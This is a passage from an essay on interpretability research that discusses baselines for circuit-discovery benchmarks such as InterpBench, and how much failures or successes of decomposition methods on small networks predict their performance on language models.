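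- *An untrained decomposition.* Its agreement with a trained one is not zero, because the best match among many random directions is always somewhat similar. In 768 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.12, close to the 0.13 in the VPD results. In the 16 dimensions of the induction network, the best of 100 would reach almost 0.6. An agreement of 0.5 is therefore well above chance in the language model and below it in the small one.
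- *A naturally trained twin.* This is a natural network with the same architecture and task as an InterpBench model. Because Gupta and colleagues assigned circuit heads at random within each layer, their labels say nothing about which of those heads the twin uses. Scored within a layer, a decomposition of the twin should get about 0.5 on average. A much higher score would mean that the scoring rule rewards something other than finding the circuit. The MLP labels are no use here, since SIIT assigns them by layer and a natural network may well use the same layers.

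### What a failure or a success implies

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is plausible because a large model contains many more mechanisms, and they interfere with one another. If it is right, researchers can use small known circuits to rule methods out with little compute.

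But small networks can also be hard in ways that large ones aren't. Edge attribution patching, for instance, may have done badly on InterpBench because the models' gradients are small. Automated circuit discovery clearly beat it there, yet the paper that introduced edge attribution patching, which Gupta and colleagues cite, is titled "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery". So at least one ranking of methods seems to depend on the test networks. Weight decomposition is also harder to apply to a network with one task because such a network has few inactive mechanisms.

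Some failures come from implementation details. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that SPD's excessive splitting under a strong minimality loss largely disappeared once they stopped masks from becoming slightly negative. The toy networks had exposed a real fault, but it didn't show that the whole approach could not work on a larger model.

One small failure may have carried over from the copying network to the CSS decomposition. A single example is not enough to show that failures generally carry over, especially since the numpy and pandas decomposition showed no sign of this.

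How much a failure should count depends on how often a good method fails for irrelevant reasons. Suppose that half of all candidate methods would work on large models, and that methods that wouldn't work still pass the small test 60 per cent of the time:

| How often a good method fails the small test | Chance that a method works on large models, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% |
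| 30% | 54% | 43% |

These invented numbers show why diagnosis matters. A failure is strong evidence against a method in the first row but hardly any in the second. Choosing InterpBench models that tolerate zeroing, softening the attention in Tracr models and running the controls would all bring an experiment closer to the first row, where a failure counts more strongly against the method.

One could test the claim directly by ranking several methods, each under several settings, by their scores on small circuits, then ranking them again by how cleanly they remove a known backdoor from a language model. The different settings are needed to provide enough comparisons, because two unrelated rankings of only the four main methods would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

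Success on small networks has already been a poor guide once. SPD recovered the columns of the toy model of superposition almost perfectly, but when Bushnaq and colleagues tried the same random-mask training on language models, a search could find masks that made the output worse than random. They added the search to VPD because of this weakness, which the toy networks had not revealed.

A pass on an InterpBench model would support only the claim that the method can trace a behaviour to the right heads in a transformer trained on one small task. The method would also have to separate circuits that share neurons, as in the rotation network, before the claim could extend to superposition. Extending it to language models would require finding an implanted behaviour among thousands of others while the rest of the model remains unexplained.
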